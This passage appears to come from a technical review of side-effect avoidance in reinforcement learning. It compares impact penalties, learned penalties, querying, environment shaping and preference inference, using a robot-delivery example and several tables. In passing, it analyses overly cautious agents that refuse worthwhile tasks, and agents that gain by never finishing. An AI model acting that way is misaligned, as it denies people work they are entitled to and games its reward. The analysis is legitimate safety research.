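Here $b$ gives the probabilities of the possible states before the agent acts, and $b'$ gives them afterward. Each of the $k$ auxiliary functions $u_i$ gives each state a score from 0 to 1, and $\bar{u}_i(b)$ is the score the agent expects under $b$. For example, one function might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it does not. If the agent's actions lower the probability that the switch works from 0.95 to 0.60, that function contributes a difference of 0.35.

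Nayebi combines the five objectives in a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough to enforce their order of priority. This requires a limit on how much the task can be worth. He proves that in a one-round game where the assistant can act, wait for a human decision or shut down, every optimal assistant waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. The assistant then chooses the policy that is best for the task among those that meet these conditions.

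This avoids the search for the right $\lambda$, because low impact always takes priority over the task. But as with Zhang and colleagues' locked features, no task reward can then justify a change that the penalty covers. The baseline in the one-round game is also an imaginary action that leaves the world as it was. In a restaurant where the belt moves by itself, that baseline would lead to the same interference as using the starting state as the baseline.

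*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also gives protection priority over the agent's own objective, but criticizes what AUP and the future-task method protect. Those methods preserve the agent's own options, whereas the paper proposes protecting the person in the agent's care from harm. Preserving the agent's options often protects the person too, since a broken vase is no use to the robot or its owner. But it may not help when a person loses an option that the agent never had.

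Other recent work keeps the general formula but penalizes harm instead of change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only actions with negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action in proportion to how often it causes harm compared with a reference action. In its medical example, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have.

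*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions that agents take through software tools by whether anyone can reverse them, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. Its classes are declared in advance, so the agent doesn't have to calculate which states it can still reach. *HarvestBench* (2026) traces its problem back to the gridworlds and these penalties, but it tests whether agents built on language models will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their task instructions don't mention the harm.

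## What the agent must be able to represent

A robot with an impact penalty doesn't need to be told that dirty rugs are bad, but it must be able to tell a dirty rug from a clean one. The methods differ in what the agent must know and what people must supply.

| Method | What the agent's state must include | Model of the dynamics | No-op | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Every feature the agent might damage | Complete | Not needed | Answers about permissions |
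| Learned penalty | The conditions under which harm occurs | For the task | Not needed | Feedback, or a simulator with penalties |
| Relative reachability | Anything whose loss should count | For reachability and delayed effects | Needed | A penalty weight |
| AUP | Anything that affects an auxiliary goal | For delayed effects | Needed | A penalty weight and auxiliary goals, which can be random |
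| Environment shaping | Only what the task requires | For the task | Not needed | Someone who notices the harm and rearranges the surroundings |

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that impact penalties such as relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method also need a warm-up period in which the agent learns about its environment. What the agent learns in a test environment may not carry over to the real one, but if it warms up in the real one, nothing prevents damage until the warm-up ends. They offer arguments rather than experiments, but the SafeLife tests fit their description. The AUP agent spent 1.1 million steps exploring and learning its auxiliary values before the penalty applied, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. Impact penalties, like learning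 from feedback, can therefore fail to prevent the first harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey compares the kinds of side effect that each method can handle. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method assumes that side effects are irreversible and avoidable, that they are certain to follow from the action, that the agent can observe them, and that they don't interfere with the task. The 2020 follow-up drops the assumption that they are avoidable. Relative reachability and the future-task method make fewer assumptions, but both still require that the agent be able to observe the side effect.

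The survey's table lists AUP and the learned penalty as indifferent to observability. The learned penalty needs only a variable for whether the agent is on the rug, not one for the dirt. The entry for AUP is harder to interpret, because Saisubramanian and colleagues also write that AUP assumes a state representation good enough to calculate the deviation.

### A feature the agent does not represent

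If the robot's state records only its location and whether it is pushing the box, a room with a clean rug and a room with a dirty one are the same state.

Zhang and colleagues' agent chooses its questions from a list of unknown features, and the rug is not on the list. In the agent's model, the route over the rug changes only the positions of the robot and the box, which the task allows. The linear program returns this six-step route as safely optimal, so the robot has no reason to ask a question. The guarantee still holds formally, since no locked or unknown feature has changed, but it covers only the features in that model.

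An agent built on a language model has no fixed list of things it can represent, so it could ask about a rug that its designers never mentioned, but designers can't rely on it to do so. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software-writing agents, argues that agents have broad knowledge from training but may fail to recover or apply what a specification leaves out. *ACCORD* (2026) examines 30 failed runs in each of two test environments, ALFWorld and AppWorld. In 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent acted before it had the information it needed. One common pattern was to find the right document and then proceed without reading it. These were task failures rather than side effects, but an agent that skips facts its task depends on seems unlikely to check reliably for facts that matter only to someone else.

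Relative reachability cannot penalize damage to a feature that the model leaves out, because it compares only the states in the model. If the model leaves out the vase, the three states in the earlier example (shelf, floor and broken) become one, which the robot can reach equally well before and after it breaks the vase. The deviation is zero, so raising $\lambda$ makes no difference. Breaking the vase adds to the penalty only if it affects something the model does include. For example, if broken glass stopped the robot from crossing part of the room, the penalty would reflect the blocked path. A vase that broke behind the sofa, out of the robot's way, would add nothing.

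A robot with no variable for the rug still receives feedback about it, but the feedback is contradictory. Suppose each push over the rug carries a penalty of 5, and one in five pushes in the training data is on the rug. If the robot's only input is whether it is pushing the box, pushes with identical descriptions receive a penalty of 5 in some cases and 0 in others. A regression model fitted to these data predicts roughly the average, 1 point per push. If the robot pushes the box at every step, the predicted penalty is 6 for the route over the rug and 10 for the detour, so it still crosses the rug. More feedback of the same kind would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

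Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this problem in their 2022 experiments by removing features from the state. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type, so the agent could learn only from whether it was pushing the box. In the driving task, they removed puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed. A designer could plausibly omit all of these features because none affects how quickly the agent reaches its goal. Without them, the agent was worse at avoiding harm in both tasks, whether it learned from human feedback or from exploration.

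Speed is of some use in predicting harm, because the car splashes people only when it drives fast. It could avoid all harm by driving slowly everywhere, but this could double its total cost, and the algorithm typically allowed at most 15 percent slack.

### What AUP can register

AUP comes closest to avoiding this problem because nobody has to specify the damaged feature. In SafeLife, for example, it reduced damage to green cells even though the task reward ignored them.

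However, the agent could observe the green cells. At each step it received a view of the 25 × 25 cells around it, and the encoder compressed these views into the auxiliary reward. The experiment shows that AUP can protect a feature missing from the reward, but it doesn't show that AUP can protect a feature the agent can't observe.

The limit follows from the AUP formula. Suppose every auxiliary reward depends only on what the robot observes, and an action stains the rug without changing anything the robot will ever observe, whatever it does next. The stain then makes no difference to $Q_i(s,a)$ for any auxiliary goal $i$, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Adding more goals of this kind would not help. But if the stain later makes the robot's wheels slip, it can reduce the robot's success at many goals. AUP could then penalize the action even though the robot has no variable for stains.

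This also explains the survey's two statements about AUP. A side effect has to change something the agent can observe, but the agent does not have to observe the side effect itself. Turner and colleagues are right that AUP works without a specification of what counts as a side effect, but it works only if side effects change the agent's observations.

Schimpf and Fluri suggest that AUP should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, even without full observability. Such an agent can calculate a penalty, but its value function can be accurate for every auxiliary goal and still not reflect the stain. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* lists partially observable environments as untested and notes that some distant effects may not show up in the auxiliary values.

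Representing more detail does not necessarily reduce side effects. The SafeLife researchers also tried encoders that compressed each image into 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and used a random combination of those numbers as the auxiliary reward. With eight training environments, the side effect score was 2.19 for the one-number encoder and between 2.49 and 2.91 for the larger ones, compared with 4.25 for an agent without the penalty. The researchers think the larger encoders did worse because the agent had more difficulty learning how well it could pursue the more complex rewards.

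Too much detail can also distract an agent. Lindner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that very fine-grained features lead an agent to base its decisions on irrelevant differences. For example, an agent that forecasts online sales should work with broad totals instead of modelling each customer. So a designer can't protect the rug just by recording everything in the room.

### The comparison with relative reachability

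The 2022 experiments include one direct comparison between learning a penalty and penalizing deviation from a baseline. Saisubramanian and colleagues could not use relative reachability in its original form because its assumptions did not hold in their setting. They still subtracted a weighted deviation from the task reward, but calculated the deviation using a model of harm the agent had learned through random queries. The baseline was taking no action in the current state. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training.

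The adapted method did poorly no matter how many queries the agent had made. It did much better with a perfect model of harm, and sometimes came close to the oracle, an agent that had the correct penalties from the start.

These results provide little evidence about the original method. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to work without information about which states are harmful, but the adapted version replaces the loss of reachability with an estimate of harm. The comparison is therefore mainly between subtracting a learned penalty from the task reward and minimizing it within a slack. The adapted method improved with a perfect model, which suggests that subtraction was sensitive to errors in the estimate, at least for the weights tested.

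The original method would probably have failed in this box-pushing task too, but for a different reason. The state recorded the robot's location, whether it was pushing the box and the type of surface it was on, but not whether that surface was dirty. A robot that pushed the box over a rug could still reach all the same states afterward, so relative reachability would not have penalized the dirt. A fairer test would add a variable for the condition of each surface. Relative reachability could then penalize the dirt without any queries, while the learned penalty would still need feedback.

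### Changing the surroundings instead

If the robot cannot represent the rug, its owner can cover the rug with a protective sheet. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) turns this idea into a method. The agent plans its task and never learns about the harm, while a person, called the designer, makes small changes to the surroundings. The agent and the designer share only a description of the environment, such as a map, and samples of the agent's planned routes.

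The designer scores each possible modification $\omega$ by

$$U_\pi(\omega) = \big(N_\pi^{E} - N_\pi^{E'}\big) - C(E,\omega).$$

$N_\pi^{E}$ is the penalty for the harm that the agent's policy $\pi$ causes in the current environment $E$, and $N_\pi^{E'}$ is the penalty for the same policy after the modification. $C(E,\omega)$ is the cost of the modification, in the same units as the penalties. Suppose the robot pushes the box over three squares of a twelve-square rug, at a penalty of 5 per square. In the researchers' box-pushing task, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. Either change eliminates the penalty of 15 but must be made to all twelve squares. The sheet therefore scores 15 − 2.4 = 12.6 and removal scores 15 − 4.8 = 10.2, so the designer tries the sheet first.

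The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent plans its task in the original environment and shares some sample routes.
2. The designer estimates the harm. If it is within their tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the designer tentatively applies the untried modification with the highest score to the original environment. If making no change scores highest, the process ends.
4. The agent plans again. If it can't finish its task within its slack, the designer rejects the modification. Otherwise, it shares new routes and the process returns to step 2.

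The process also ends when the designer has tried every modification. The designer then keeps the environment with the least harm of those tested.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that this procedure is admissible, meaning that the agent can still finish within its slack and causes no more harm than it did originally. This holds because the designer starts with the original environment and replaces it only with a less harmful one in which the agent can still do its task. The harm may still exceed the designer's tolerance, because the available changes may be too weak or too expensive. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the agent's exact policy rather than inferring it from samples.

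A modification is certain to leave the agent's policy unchanged if the features that the designer changes are separate from those that determine the policy. The robot has no variable for the rug, so it will take the same route whether the rug is bare, covered or gone. The missing variable makes the other methods fail, but here it lets the owner protect the rug without slowing the delivery. Covering the rug with a sheet also protects it if the robot later takes a different route, whereas moving it out of the current path may not.

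Shaping the environment can also prevent harm that the agent cannot avoid on its own. If the rug runs from wall to wall, the querying robot stops, and a robot with a learned penalty can only reduce the dirt. If a sheet covers the rug, the robot can make its delivery without dirtying the rug.

### Results and limits of shaping

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested box-pushing with 24 possible modifications, a slack of zero and no tolerance for harm. After seeing at most five sample routes, the simulated designer found a modification that prevented all harm without changing the agent's policy. This worked whether or not the harm in a layout was avoidable. Considering only three varied modifications gave similar results and halved the number the designer had to evaluate.

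The feedback method did worse, but the zero slack put it at a disadvantage, because avoiding the rug may require a detour and covering it does not. An agent that learned to avoid the rug could not take a longer route, so it went back to its original plan if it found no equally fast alternative.

In the driving task, the cars had 25 percent slack, and the designer could lower speed limits or fill potholes. In the 2022 version of this test, a designer who considered every modification prevented all harm after seeing ten sample routes, while a designer limited to four modifications only reduced the harm.

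Shaping has a clearer advantage when many agents share an environment, because filling one pothole protects the passengers of every car that drives over it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated between 10 and 300 cars on the same roads. With few cars, feedback sometimes did as well as shaping, but it required up to 500 responses per car, or up to 150,000 for 300 cars.

Shaping still requires a designer who recognizes the harm, can predict the agent's behavior from a few routes, and has the authority and skill to make changes. A homeowner can cover the rug with a sheet, but won't do so without having thought about the dirt under the box. Potholes can be filled only by a road authority.

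The researchers simulated the designer and supplied the list of modifications, so the experiments do not show how well real people would choose. Their user survey provides some evidence that people would be willing to try. About 74 percent of participants said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64 percent of those said they would pay $10 for it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent modification to the environment may interfere with the agent's later tasks or with other agents, or create new side effects. Their algorithm avoids this issue by assuming that the agent repeats one task. They also note that the designer can't easily tell whether a modification will change the agent's route, because that depends on a model the designer doesn't have. Their survey advises against shaping the environment when the agent's model and policy change often,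 since a layout that suits one version of the robot may not suit the next.

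## Separating harmful change from harmless change

An agent that can represent every change it makes still has to tell the harmful changes from the harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The plant can make its product through several reactions, each with different waste products. The system receives a reward proportional to the production rate and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, relative to a plant that isn't running.

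Suppose two reactions make a product at the same rate, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste per hour and the other releases 10 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per kilogram, the toxic reaction incurs $\lambda$ per hour and the harmless one incurs $10\lambda$, so the system prefers the toxic one. If the designer raises $\lambda$ far enough, the system shuts the plant down. No value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the harmless reaction, because the penalty doesn't account for how poisonous the waste is.

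A penalty on change also discourages beneficial changes. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while making its product, people would want it to do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to. Lindner and colleagues concede that very good unexpected effects may be unlikely, but argue that an assessment of impact penalties should still count them.

The designer could penalize toxicity instead of mass. AUP allows this because the designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. But Lindner and colleagues point out that those goals would have to be roughly right across all the states the agent might reach. The designer could therefore make the same mistakes in writing them as in writing the reward.

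Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, largely accepts this criticism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values. She gave Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but they may mind if it was special in some way. To treat the two cases differently, the measure needs some information about what people want.

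Krakovna suggested supplying information about people's preferences through the features that the impact measure uses or through weights on the options it protects. One objection is that a designer who has to learn these preferences anyway might as well learn the whole reward. Krakovna was unsure how to answer this, but thought that a separate term for low impact might make the reward easier to interpret.

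### Three routes compared

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A robot must deliver a box by one of three routes. Harm is the number of minutes of delay the owner would accept to prevent the damage. Impact is the number of objects altered, so crushing five pieces of scrap scores higher than staining one rug.

| Route | Time in minutes | Effect | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
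| A | 10 | Stains a rug | 10 | 1 |
| B | 12 | Crushes scrap | 0 | 5 |
| C | 20 | None | 0 | 0 |

Counting time and harm together, the owner loses 20 minutes with A, 12 with B and 20 with C, so B is clearly best.

A robot with an impact penalty minimizes time plus $\lambda$ times impact. Its totals are $10 + \lambda$ for A, $12 + 5\lambda$ for B and 20 for C. It takes A if $\lambda$ is below 10 and C if above. It never takes B, because A is faster and has less impact.

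Replacing the weight with slack would not fix this, because the problem is the impact measure rather than how the robot combines it with time. Among the routes that take at most two minutes longer than the fastest, A still has the lowest impact. A weight would work, though, if the robot applied it to harm instead of impact. The totals would then be $10 + 10\lambda$, 12 and 20, and the robot would take B whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.2.

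A robot with an accurate learned penalty and a slack of 2 takes B, because the slack rules out C and B has a lower penalty than A. (This treats slack as a limit on the whole route and ignores the stricter limit on each step.) If the feedback never covered the rug, however, the robot predicts a penalty of zero for both A and B, so it takes A, the fastest route, and stains the rug.

Zhang and colleagues' querying robot treats the rug and the scrap as locked until the owner says otherwise, so its safe starting route is C. Suppose it may ask about only one of them and chooses by minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the largest possible loss from asking the wrong question. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner would have permitted only the scrap. The robot then takes 20 minutes instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the scrap, the worst case is that the owner would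 have permitted only the rug. The robot then takes 20 minutes instead of 10, a regret of 10. It therefore asks about the rug, the owner says no, and it takes C. If it could ask about both, it would find B.

Minimax regret picks the wrong object for the single question because it ignores how likely the owner is to permit each change. On average, asking about the rug saves 10 minutes times the probability that the owner permits a stain, and asking about the scrap saves 8 minutes times the probability that the owner permits crushing it. Asking about the scrap is better if the owner is more than 1.25 times as likely to permit crushing it as to permit a stain. Most owners would surely rather let a robot crush scrap than stain a rug, so even a rough guess about what people mind would have led the robot to ask about the scrap, saving the owner 8 minutes here.

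### When every route does some harm

Now suppose that C is blocked and the owner wanted to keep the scrap, so crushing it has a harm of 4. The delivery is worth 30 minutes to the owner. The robot can also stay where it is. After subtracting time and harm, A is worth 10, B is worth 14 and staying put is worth 0.

| Method | What the robot does | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty with a slack of 2 | Takes B | 14 |
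| Impact penalty with λ below 20 | Takes A | 10 |
| Impact penalty with λ above 20 | Stays put | 0 |
| Questions about both objects | Stays put | 0 |

Slack gives the best result here, and refusing to act deprives the owner of a delivery that was worth some damage. But if both harms were ten times as large, the owner would lose 22 minutes overall with B and 80 with A, so refusing would be the right choice. The robot with slack would still take B, because slack limits the time it may lose but not the harm it may cause. The robot with an impact penalty would also behave as before, because its impact scores would be the same.

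Slack also limits how much longer a route the robot will take, regardless of how much harm the longer route would avoid. With a slack of 2, the robot takes two extra minutes to avoid a harm of 0.1, but it won't take three to avoid a harm of 100. Weighting the learned harm would handle both cases sensibly if the owner could express harm in minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose slack partly so that designers wouldn't have to make this conversion.

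A robot could combine the methods by using slack to choose among routes and stopping to ask the owner if the predicted harm exceeds a limit. The constrained MDP of Srivastava and colleagues already limits expected harm. But such a limit requires a reasonable estimate of the harm, so it would not protect a rug that the feedback never covered.

### Harms nobody thought to ask about

Impact researchers can reply that B is the wrong test. Their penalty is meant for harms that nobody has yet identified, so nobody can be expected to ask about them or give feedback on them. Turner and colleagues do not assume that designers can specify all the relevant constraints, and they contrast their method with Zhang and colleagues' list of permitted changes on this ground.

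Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game. In each round, the designer writes or corrects the reward, and the agent optimizes it. The aim is to do well over all the rounds. An agent that is too cautious at first wastes some time, but one that causes irreversible damage does worse in every later round that the damage affects. They therefore describe $\lambda$, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified.

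In the three-route example, suppose nobody has thought about the rug. The robot with the learned penalty takes A. A robot with $\lambda$ above 10 takes C, which is eight minutes slower than B but leaves the rug clean. The designer can then tell the robot that the scrap doesn't matter, and the robot can take B next time. On this view, the lost minutes are a trade-off for protection against an unknown mistake.

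This is a good reply to the complaint that impact penalties are inefficient. It is less convincing when the unknown harm has a low impact score, because a designer who doesn't know about the rug has no reason to set $\lambda$ above 10. The reply also works better for measures of lost options than for simple counts of change. Toxic waste in a river would interfere with any auxiliary goal that involves clean water or live fish, while extra oxygen would interfere with few goals. So AUP could distinguish the plant's two reactions if its auxiliary goals covered the river, but a penalty on mass could not. The bucket of special water is a harder case, because losing the water may affect only its owner's goals.

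In the interview, Krakovna described the purpose of this research as "minimalistic value alignment". The agent may not do exactly what people want, but it should at least avoid catastrophes. A stained rug is a minor failure by that standard, but it matters much more for a household robot, whose side effects will mostly be about that size.

### Preferences visible in the surroundings

A robot may be able to learn that the rug matters without asking anyone. People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves, so Shah and colleagues try to infer from the room's state which parts of the arrangement those people care about, instead of having the robot protect everything.

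In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The vase is still intact, even though Alice could easily have broken it, so the robot can infer that she was avoiding it. The room also has carpets, but they would look the same whether or not she liked walking on them, so the robot can learn little about her preferences from their condition.

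Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes this inference from a single state. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she usually picks better actions but picks almost at random when the options are about equally good. For any set of weights $\theta$, the robot can then calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room in its present state $s_0$:

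$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that Alice might have followed before the robot arrived. The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed state as likely as possible, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. The robot then optimizes

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}},$$

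where $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the inferred weights and $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ the weights in its instructions. Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of the task, whereas in an impact penalty it sets the importance of avoiding change.

As a simplified example, suppose that half of Alice's convenient routes would break the vase and that she picks a route at random for each trip. If she doesn't mind breaking the vase, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving one trip and about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving ten. If she always avoids breaking it, it is certain to survive. An intact vase is therefore weak evidence that she avoids breaking it after one trip, and strong evidence after ten. If none of her routes go near the vase, it survives whether or not she minds breaking it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

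Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two impact penalties in small gridworlds. One penalized any change from the starting state's features, and the other was relative reachability with an inaction baseline. In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Environment | What the robot should do | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Walk around the vase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
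| Toy train | Leave the moving train alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple trees | Harvest apples, although its instructions give no task | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, with a reward for the train | Use a battery to keep the train running | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, with no reward for the train | Use a battery to keep the train running | No | No | Yes |
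| Vase far from Alice's route | Walk around the vase | Yes | Yes | No |

The battery tests come closest to the three-route example, because the robot has to make one change to get a better result. Nobody can replace a used battery, so both impact penalties discourage the robot from using one. With RLSP, the robot sees that a battery is missing and the train is running, and infers that Alice prefers a working train to a spare battery. In the toy train test, the robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place.

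The last row shows the main weakness of the method. Alice's shortest path never went near the vase, so the robot put almost no weight on the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. Both impact penalties protected the vase. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point and considered every possible one, because some of the resulting routes passed the vase. A vase that no plausible route passes would still be at risk.

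The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still tends to learn what to avoid, because the vase seems to have survived for longer, but it gets worse at learning what she wants done. For example, if it thinks Alice took a hundred steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she doesn't much care about apples. This makes the method more reliable for learning which side effects to avoid than for learning which tasks to do.

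In the three-route example, a clean rug in a busy hallway would suggest that people take care of it, while a partly crushed heap of scrap would suggest that they don't mind it being crushed. A robot using RLSP could then choose B without asking. But if nobody had ever moved a heavy box through the hallway, the clean rug would be much weaker evidence. Robots often do things that people in the same place have never done, so this problem may be common.

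Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. They give the robot a complete model of the environment and hand-written features, and they tune $\lambda$ for every method they compare. Some preferences don't show in what people do. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The apple result may also be unwelcome, because a robot that infers tasks might carry out one of those instead of the task Alice gave it.

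### What other people can still do

The bucket example suggests another approach, which is to measure what a change does to the people affected by it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. Their agent does its task and stops, and then someone else uses the same environment. When the agent reaches a final state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward $r_1$ plus a term for how well others can do from there:

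$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

Each function $V$ gives the total reward that another person could expect to earn from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is correct. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's expected future reward, respectively. Before the final state, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

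This formula closely resembles the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, except that their reward measures what the agent itself could do next. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the difference in a simulated kitchen, where one cook prepares a meal and another follows. They compared their agent with one that ignored the next cook and one that imagined doing the next cook's task itself. The table shows how each agent affected the next cook.

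| Scenario | How the agent could help | Ignores the next cook | Imagines itself as the next cook | Considers the next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Close the fridge so the food doesn't spoil | Can't cook | No delay | No delay |
| Peanut | Disinfect the kitchen for someone with allergies | Can't cook | Can't cook | No delay |
| Salt | Put the salt back within reach | Can't cook | One extra step | No delay |
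| Cookies | Start heating the oven | No delay | Saves two steps | Saves two steps |

Helping took the agent one extra step in every scenario except the peanut one, where disinfecting took two. The agent that imagined itself as the next cook cleaned the kitchen but did not disinfect it, because it had no allergies. It also put the salt on the top shelf, which it could reach and the next cook could not. Preserving the agent's own options can therefore fail to protect other people. But the comparison is not a full test of the 2020 method, because the imagined-self version had no baseline. The considerate agent also knew exactly what the next cook needed, which a real agent would have to find out.

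The formula rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm, and giving too much weight to others can be wasteful. In a second environment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. With a small caring coefficient, the first agent returned the key on its way out and lost little or nothing by doing so. With a large coefficient, it also carried extra materials to the factory, and lost more than the second agent gained.

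In the 2021 version of *Be Considerate*, the two agents worked at the same time, and $\alpha_2$ was the weight the first agent gave to the second agent's reward. When $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent left with the key, and the rewards were −24 for itself and −123 for the second. Returning the key lowered its own reward by 1, to −25, and raised the second agent's by 90, to −33. It therefore returned the key once $\alpha_2$ was above 1/90, and the total rose from −147 to −58. When $\alpha_2$ was above 1, it let the second agent use the key first, which left the total unchanged. The designer could choose from a wide range of good values, unlike with some impact penalties, because the measure responded strongly to the harm and not to harmless changes.

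Giving different people separate coefficients creates further problems. In one example, three agents share a path that crosses a garden, and the second agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the second agent, the first agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. Whoever sets the coefficients therefore decides whose interests count for more. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so equal coefficients don't guarantee equal treatment.

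A designer who wants the agent to avoid harm without also trying to help can replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start. In a test with a shared toy, an agent using the original formula moved the toy closer to most of the others, while an agent using this version left it in place because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

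All these versions depend on a reasonable estimate of what other people want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate could make the agent's behavior harmful. In some cases, the agent can also gain by never finishing, because its effects on others reduce its reward only at the end. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use a simpler estimate: the agent imagines the reward it would receive in the other's position. They expect such methods to complement impact penalties. Their estimate assumes that the agent and the other want at least some of the same things, so it could fail in the peanut allergy example.

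### Counting blocked goals instead of changed facts

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, provide a more direct comparison between minimizing change and protecting other people's goals. They work with symbolic planning, in which a state is a list of facts that are true or false and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They define three kinds of side effect:

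- A fluent side effect is a changed fact that the goal did not call for.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach a goal that it could have reached before.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach its goal by following its existing plan, even if a different plan would work.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

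To protect these goals, Klassen and colleagues extend the truck's planning problem. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner saves a copy of the resulting state. It then tries to reach each animal's goal from that copy, using only that animal's actions, and restores the copy before trying the next goal. The planner may skip a goal, but this adds a penalty, so in the plan with the lowest total penalty, the truck leaves as many goals as possible within reach.

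| Planning method | Changed facts | Animal goals blocked (of 3) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore side effects | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Minimize changed facts | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Protect goals | Not reported | 1 | 38 seconds |

When the truck minimized changed facts, it left the world closer to its original state but was no better for the animals. In one problem from the "floortile" domain, minimizing change reduced the number of changed facts from 6 to 2 but blocked one goal that the ordinary plan had left open. In the storage problems, however, it left every goal open when the ordinary plan had blocked two. Counting changes is therefore an unreliable way to judge harm, although it sometimes helps.

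The goal-protecting planner had an advantage because it had a complete list of the goals later used to score it. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted goals more. Their planner also considers only what others can do immediately after the robot finishes. The choice between the two methods resembles the choice between B and C. A planner with a good list can make harmless changes freely, but without a list it has more reason to leave things alone.

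An agent can affect others by changing what they know or believe, without any physical change. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith study these effects in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). They report that extending an existing method for physical side effects can prevent some of them in certain cases, but they still consider the problem an important challenge.

### Using impact scores to decide when to ask

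Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high score on an impact measure as a sign that it should ask the designer for feedback, instead of subtracting the score from its reward. The measure would then have to find changes worth discussing, and a person would decide whether they were harmful. Lindner and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and do not test it.

In the three-route example, the result depends on the threshold for asking. If the robot asks only before taking a route with an impact above 3, it will take its fastest route, A, which has an impact of 1, and stain the rug without asking. Yet it would ask about the harmless scrap. With a threshold below 1, the robot would ask about A, be refused, ask about B and then take it. This is the right result, but it takes as many questions as asking about both objects from the start.

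A better trigger may be a conflict between the penalty and the task, which Lindner and colleagues mention as a case where feedback could help. Suppose $\lambda$ is 12, so the robot would take C by default. The penalty then blocks two faster routes, which would save 10 and 8 minutes. The robot could ask about each in turn and keep C as its safe choice until the owner answers. If nobody is available, the penalty still protects the rug. If the owner answers, the robot doesn't have to spend eight minutes avoiding scrap. This resembles TurnTrout's 2018 proposal to ask about effects whose penalties block many otherwise good plans.

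Shah and colleagues make a related suggestion for preferences inferred from the surroundings. The inferred reward usually favors leaving things as they are, while the instructions usually require some change. In their experiments, the robot added the two together, but they suggest that it could instead tell its owner about any conflict and ask for more information. For example, if the robot inferred from a clean rug that its owner cared about the rug, it could mention the rug specifically, even if the owner had never thought to list it.

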